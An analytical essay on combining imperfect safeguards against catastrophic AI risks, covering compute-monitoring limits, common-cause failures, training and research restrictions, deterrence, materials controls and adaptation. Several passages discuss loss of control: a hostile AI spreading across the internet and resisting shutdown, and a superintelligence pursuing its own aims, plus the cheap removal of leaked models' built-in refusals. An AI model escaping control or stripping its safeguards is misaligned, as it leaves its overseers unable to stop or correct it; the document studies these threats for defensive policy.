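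There is no reliable public count of devices that contain these checks. Old equipment may lack them, and the free image editor GIMP does not have them. Crime figures reflect these gaps. In 2013, about 60 per cent of the counterfeit money that the US Secret Service recovered in the United States was made on inkjet or laser printers, up from less than 1 per cent two decades earlier. The checks may have prevented many more forgeries, but these figures don't measure that.

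Forgery nevertheless remains a small problem. The European Central Bank reported that about 554,000 counterfeit euro notes were found in 2024, or 18 for every million genuine ones in circulation. If they averaged €50, their total face value was about €28 million, which is trivial for the euro area's economy. Watermarks and holograms are hard to print at home, shops and banks check notes, and a forger has to risk arrest repeatedly to spend a large sum. A forged note also harms only the person left holding it, so the damage adds up slowly.

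The banknote checks show that manufacturers can put a safeguard into ordinary devices without spying on anyone. The device checks the image itself and does not report the user to the police. Most people never notice the check, because few have a legitimate reason to copy banknotes.

But central banks design banknotes to be easy to recognise, and nobody who builds a dangerous model has to mark it. A device could refuse to load files on a list of known dangerous models, which would stop some careless users, but a determined user could alter the file until it no longer matched. Dangerous models also leave less room for gaps than counterfeiting does. A check that worked on nine machines in ten would leave 100 million of the billion machines in the earlier example uncovered, and the stricter target allowed only 10,000.

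## Judging whether layered partial measures reduce risk

Copiers fail to block many forged banknotes, but shops, banks and the police catch some of the rest. Security planners call this layering of imperfect safeguards defence in depth, because harm follows only if every layer fails. If it also works against catastrophes, a government that can monitor only nine in ten dangerous computers may still be able to keep the risk tolerable.

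Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the idea to events that could kill everyone. They describe three layers:

- Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe begins.
- Response stops a catastrophe from growing into a global one.
- Resilience lets humanity survive a global catastrophe, for instance because some people live in isolated places or have years of stored food.

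A danger has to get past every layer to cause extinction, so the probability that it does is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then ends the human species. Monitoring computers is a form of prevention, so it mainly reduces c.

Suppose c is 40 per cent, g is 10 per cent and e is 1 per cent, so p is 0.04 per cent. Cutting c by ten percentage points lowers p by a quarter, while cutting g by five points halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which of the three probabilities their budget can halve the most times. Sometimes spending on one layer would achieve nothing. For example, nobody could keep the damage from a large asteroid local after it hit, so the researchers would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing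 food.

This rule usually favours several moderate measures over one extreme measure, because each further halving of risk in the same layer tends to cost more. Suppose the first halving in any layer costs $1 billion and each later one costs twice as much as the last. Ten halvings reduce the risk about a thousandfold. A government that made all ten through monitoring would need 99.9 per cent coverage and would pay $1,023 billion. If it made four through monitoring (94 per cent coverage) and three in each of two other layers, it would get the same reduction for $29 billion. These prices are invented, but the potential saving is the best argument for incomplete measures.

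Resilience is less useful here than the formula suggests. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of humanity as devastation, and a shelter that saves the species would not prevent those 1.2 billion deaths. Refuges are also unreliable. *No Place to Hide*, a study of which regions would best withstand events such as nuclear war, pandemics and huge volcanic eruptions, found no place resilient to all of them. Australia did best, but it would still need continued trade and cooperation.

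Unlike a volcano, a hostile AI could search for survivors. Response might also fail against it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett mentions a RAND report on ways to stop an AI that had spread across the internet. The options included shutting down the global internet and setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Even these might not work, since some data centres have shielding. Prevention therefore has to provide nearly all of the protection against loss of control.

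### When safeguards fail together

Prevention can itself have several layers. Suppose monitoring stops 90 per cent of attempts to start a pandemic, DNA suppliers stop 80 per cent of the rest, and the police stop 70 per cent of what remains. If the three fail independently, the share of attempts that gets through is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent.

Now suppose that in 5 per cent of attempts a common cause defeats all three. The attacker might be skilled enough to plan around every safeguard, or might have help from an official. The share that gets through becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006, or about 5.6 per cent, roughly nine times the original 0.6 per cent. Some dependence is likely if, as Righetti argues, people who succeed in the laboratory are also better at evading suppliers and the police.

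The table gives the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe if one in ten of the attempts that get through succeeds.

| Attempts a year | No safeguards | Independent safeguards | Safeguards with a common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 39% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Over 99.99% | 6% | 43% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |

Whether the layers are good enough depends mostly on the number of attempts. The independent safeguards keep the risk below 1 per cent for up to about 17 attempts a year. The flawed ones do so for one attempt a year, but not for two.

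Righetti's figures for lone bioterrorists imply about five attempts a year once AI coaches people well, which is between those two numbers. That estimate could be badly wrong, since the highest answers Righetti collected would mean 2,000 attempts a year by science graduates alone. The table's last row matches the earlier example of 10,000 careless owners. Safeguards of this quality would be useless against them unless the law first led most of them to take care.

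Attempts also accumulate over time. One attempt a year for a century carries the same total risk as 100 attempts in one year, so the risk over the century is again 6 per cent or 43 per cent. A country that relies on layers like these needs to keep improving them unless the danger is temporary.

A planner who suspects a common-cause failure should prioritize independence over strength when choosing the next safeguard. A fourth safeguard that stops 90 per cent of attempts but fails along with the others lowers the share of attempts that get through only from 5.6 to 5.1 per cent. One that stops half of attempts but keeps working when the others fail lowers it to 2.8 per cent.

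Risk also depends on when the safeguards fail. A stolen signing key might disable all of them for a year. If that happened in one year out of 20, rather than in one attempt out of 20, the average yearly risk with 100 attempts would be about 11 per cent instead of 43, because the successful attacks would be concentrated in the bad years and civilisation can end only once. However, attackers might wait for such a year if they could tell when the safeguards were down.

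Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that their analysis leaves out interactions between layers. In their example, travel restrictions in a pandemic might slow the disease but also slow the search for a treatment. They also describe the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack had closed one airport, and the diverted planes crowded another so badly that pilots had to taxi along the runway, where two planes collided. Someone who had assessed the two airports separately would have missed that danger.

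### How long does a lower limit delay the danger?

Some measures are worth having because they postpone a danger, even if they can't stop it. Suppose a government lowers its monitoring limit a thousandfold, from 16,000 H100s to 16. Eventually a cluster just below the new limit will be able to do what took almost 16,000 chips before. If the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, this takes log(1,000) ÷ log(r) years:

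| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay from a limit 1,000 times lower |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 3.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years |

These are the longest delays the new limit could achieve. They could be shorter if inspectors miss clusters above the limit, since clusters of 16 or even 100 chips are very hard to find, or if someone gets hold of a finished model.

A delay reduces risk permanently if people use it to finish a defence. Suppose attackers would otherwise get a dangerous capability in four years, a good defence will be ready in eight, and each unprotected year carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Without a delay, the total risk over the four unprotected years is 34 per cent. A delay of 1.7 years lowers it to 22 per cent, three years lowers it to 10 per cent, and 6.3 years removes it. If nobody is working on a defence, people gain the extra years but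 face the same danger afterwards.

Scher and colleagues want a delay for a different purpose, to learn how to make superintelligence safe. They would consider lifting their restrictions once researchers had, among other things, solved such problems repeatedly over many years and broadly agreed on which methods work. They think this could take decades and that five years might be too short. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a lower limit provides only a fraction of the time they want.

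### Not training dangerous models, or not releasing them

The surest way to keep people from running a dangerous model is for nobody to train it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and records which could cause or worsen others. One is the creation of a dangerous model, which he classes as almost impossible to reverse. Eight of the other 14 could lead directly to it, including smuggled chips, better algorithms and states that refuse inspection. A ban on training therefore protects the measures that come after it, but it depends on many other measures working first.

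A developer who has trained a dangerous model can keep the weights private, but *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons not to rely on this. Thieves or insiders may leak the weights. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company began giving researchers access on request. Anyone who has the weights can often remove the model's built-in refusals cheaply. Other developers may also decide to publish their own models' weights.

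Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so stopping those models from spreading is still much easier than watching a billion computers. It gets harder as training becomes cheaper. By 2024, according to an estimate Bernardi and colleagues cite, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Suppose each developer of a dangerous model has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of publishing or losing it. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 6 per cent with three developers and 44 per cent with 29.

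Withholding models has drawbacks, because open release lets outsiders examine them, encourages innovation and keeps a few companies from holding all the power. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that developers of advanced models could give access only to responsible researchers. This would preserve some of the outside scrutiny but little of the freedom to build on a model without asking permission.

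### Restricting the research that lowers the threshold

If governments could slow the fall in the compute required, every other delay would last longer. For example, a limit 1,000 times lower gives 6.3 years of delay if the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, but 17 years if it falls by a factor of only 1.5.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on training that combines chips at many sites, and on better design and manufacture of AI chips. An international body would divide this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and banned research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Scientists could still develop AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing diseases or discovering drugs.

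Governments and scientists have controlled research before. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about building nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. It is still unclear whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to explain how a hydrogen bomb worked. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to limit their own experiments with recombinant DNA. From 1994, an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

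Inspectors would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could plausibly keep in touch with 5,000 people. But about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

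How much the wider group matters depends on how progress happens. Most improvements are small and add up, so a ban that stopped nine researchers in ten would probably slow them considerably. But if one person makes a breakthrough and publishes a far more efficient method, every reader needs less computing power to reach dangerous capability. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with common hardware could be hard to detect, especially if they were pursuing an entirely different approach to AI.

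AI could also do the research itself, and then interviews with human researchers would reveal much less. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that companies are already racing to automate this work. Governments that want to rely on research restrictions would therefore have to adopt them before AI can replace most researchers.

### Deterrence, stigma and control of materials

Military strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an attack harder to carry out, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker with retaliation. Punishment does little to deter someone who wants to die in the catastrophe, but it can strongly deter companies, governments and careless owners. Barnett argues that an agreement to restrain AI needs the threat of punishment, because states must expect that others will catch violations and act on them, in extreme cases with military force.

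Stigma can work even when people break the rules. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it on a large scale, which shows that a signature is weak evidence of compliance. Even so, *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that the ban probably greatly reduced the influence of such weapons, since hardly any state will claim to have them and scientists cannot admit to working on them. Scher and colleagues hope for a similar effect on AI research, because most researchers want to obey the law and have a respectable job.

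Deterrence and stigma have an advantage over most other safeguards because they reduce the number of attempts. In the earlier example with a common-cause failure, cutting attempts from 100 to 50 a year lowers the yearly risk from 43 to 24 per cent, even if the other safeguards don't improve.

Controls on materials are also just as useful whether an attacker's AI runs on 10,000 chips or on one, because a supplier can refuse to sell dangerous DNA in either case. Pilz and colleagues recommend screening DNA orders and controlling laboratory equipment because both can stop an attacker who already has the necessary knowledge. This protection would weaken only if people learned from AI how to do without the controlled items.

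Even good physical controls can take a lot of money and effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that limiting nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and military confrontation, even though the weapons' dependence on enriched uranium made the limits easier to enforce.

### Building defences before the capability spreads

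Cheaper AI helps defenders too. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple formula. A developer spends i on training. The price of hardware, f_h, determines how many operations that money buys, and the quality of the algorithms, f_a, determines how well a model trained with those operations performs. Performance is therefore f_a(f_h(i)).

As hardware and algorithms improve, each level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. This is called the access effect. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, and in 2021 it cost $5. Any given budget also produces a better model, which is called the performance effect. Large developers benefit from this too, so they can stay ahead while others catch up to their earlier models.

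Suppose a large company is the first to train a model that can find serious flaws in power station software. Some years later a small firm can afford to train an equivalent, and eventually an individual can. By then the large company has a much better model, and it could have used the intervening years to find the flaws and help the power companies fix them. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious people the critical period. They want governments to require leading developers to test for such capabilities and share what they find, so that defenders can use this time to prepare.

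The critical period could be short. If dangerous capabilities reached consumer graphics cards within about a year, as other capabilities have, software companies might have time to fix their worst flaws, but a country could hardly rebuild its power grid. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, accept that governments may sometimes need to gain time by limiting irresponsible people's access to compute. Monitoring and limiting access lengthen the critical period, and the defences built during it give these measures lasting value.

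The leaders' advantage also shrinks in fields where a better model eventually stops being more useful, because followers then catch up. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now achieves little there. A large company could still run many more copies of its model than an individual could, which helps with tasks like checking software.

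A dangerous capability might also appear first in a small specialised model. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as GPT-3. The consumer graphics card in the earlier examples could do 10^20 operations in 12 days. AlphaFold is not a weapon, but a harmful biological tool that took similar compute to train could be within reach of individuals from the start, with no critical period.

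### Adapting to capabilities that have already spread

Bernardi and colleagues examine what people can do after a capability has spread. They follow the path from a harmful use of AI, through the first harm, to the wider damage, and look for ways to interrupt it at each stage:

- Avoidance makes harmful use rarer. A company could hide its employees' contact details from criminals who want to send them fraudulent emails, and courts could punish those who do.
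- Defence makes the harmful use less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff to recognise such emails and let very few of them open its most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds. The company could have planted false documents among the real ones, so that a thief would not know which to trust.

Remedies for an attack on a power grid would include spare equipment and plans for rapid repair. None of this requires inspecting private computers, and much of it also helps against storms, accidents and attackers who use no AI.

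It is much harder to say how well adaptation works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience to AI uneven and largely untested, and finds little evidence on how attackers' and defenders' uses of AI interact. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how well a society could cope with particular shocks, starting by defining the outcome to measure and tracing the causes that could lead to the shock. A government could apply this method to a power failure or a pandemic, then run an exercise to time its response. Until it has done so, it should not assign a written plan a figure such as 80 per cent when estimating how much risk each layer removes.

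Scher and colleagues doubt that adaptation can be enough. They expect AI to help create some technologies that are cheap to attack with and practically impossible to defend against, possibly including biological weapons. Attackers may also have the advantage at first in fields where defenders would eventually win. For example, AI might become able to attack a country's critical computer systems before anyone has used AI to protect them all. Superintelligence could also create entirely new dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology or new ways of manipulating people. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one such technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

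Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, takes the opposite view in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that making good use of "adaptation buffers" is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes such a buffer as the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible, which is much the same as the critical period.

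Adaptation can be worthwhile even if defence sometimes fails. If controls on AI are going to fail within a few years, a country that has spent those years on vaccines and secure software will be better off than one that has spent them only on inspections. Even a weapon that nobody can defend against does not always make it necessary to monitor computers. A new virus might defeat every vaccine but still require DNA that a supplier could refuse to sell.

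Scher and colleagues have the stronger case when an attack would need no scarce materials and would spread faster than anyone could respond, and also when the danger is an AI that nobody can control. Pilz and colleagues concede much of this. They note that a developer can hardly use an uncontrollable model for defence, and that even a very good protein predictor may not find cures for poisons designed with a somewhat weaker predictor. They advise governments to prepare restrictions early for capabilities that strongly favour attackers, and accept that compute oversight and defensive technology may both be inadequate.

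The dispute is therefore partly about which danger comes first. Adaptation looks promising against fraud and many cyberattacks, because victims can recover and defenders can repair their systems. It is less promising against engineered pandemics, where defense has to rely more on controlling materials. Nobody has shown that adaptation would help much against a superintelligence that pursues its own aims.

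### A checklist for combining measures

Before counting several measures as separate layers, an assessor should ask what could make each one fail at the same time as the others, whether it becomes weaker as the danger threshold falls, and whether it could make people feel safer than they are.

| Measure | Failure it may share with others | As the danger threshold falls | Possible false assurance |
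|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring large clusters | A major power refuses inspection | Weakens, and misses the danger once one ordinary machine is enough | Coverage rises while the number of unmonitored chips stays the same |
| Not training or releasing dangerous models | One developer refuses to cooperate, or a thief takes the weights | Weakens as more developers can afford the training | A developer deletes a model, but a copy survives |
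| Restricting research | A major power refuses inspection, or AI takes over the research | Slows the fall, but can't reverse it | Progress continues in secret |
| Deterrence and stigma | War or mistrust between the main powers | Weakens as more people who are hard to identify become able to act | A state signs a treaty and breaks it |
| Control of materials | A skilled attacker evades suppliers and police alike | Keeps its force | The next attack needs no materials |
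| Defence and adaptation | An attack disables the power or networks that responders need | Keeps its force if ready in time | Nobody has tested the plans |

The most important shared failure in the table is a political one, the refusal of states to accept international inspection. In Barnett's analysis, such a refusal makes it harder to track old and new chips and to trust the monitoring equipment. It could also directly cause research restrictions to fail and lead to the training of a dangerous model. One refusal could therefore defeat all three layers of a plan that consists of chip tracking, monitored data centres and a research ban. Adding DNA screening and stocks of protective equipment would give the plan two layers that a country can maintain by itself. However, Barnett considers a refusal of inspections reversible, but not the publication of a dangerous model, so it makes sense to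 spend more on preventing publication.

As the threshold falls, an assessor should also recalculate the strength of each layer rather than reuse the previous year's figure. Suppose monitoring stops 90 per cent of attempts today but will stop only 10 per cent once ordinary computers are enough. If the other safeguards in the earlier example stay the same and all of them fail independently, the share of attempts that gets through rises from 0.6 to 5.4 per cent, about the same increase as the common-cause failure produced. More people would probably be able to make an attempt, too.

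False assurance is dangerous because it changes what people allow. Suppose a government introduces a safeguard that it believes stops 90 per cent of attempted attacks, and therefore lets a company publish a model that makes attempts ten times as common. If the safeguard does stop 90 per cent, the expected number of successful attacks stays the same. If it stops only 80 per cent, that number doubles.
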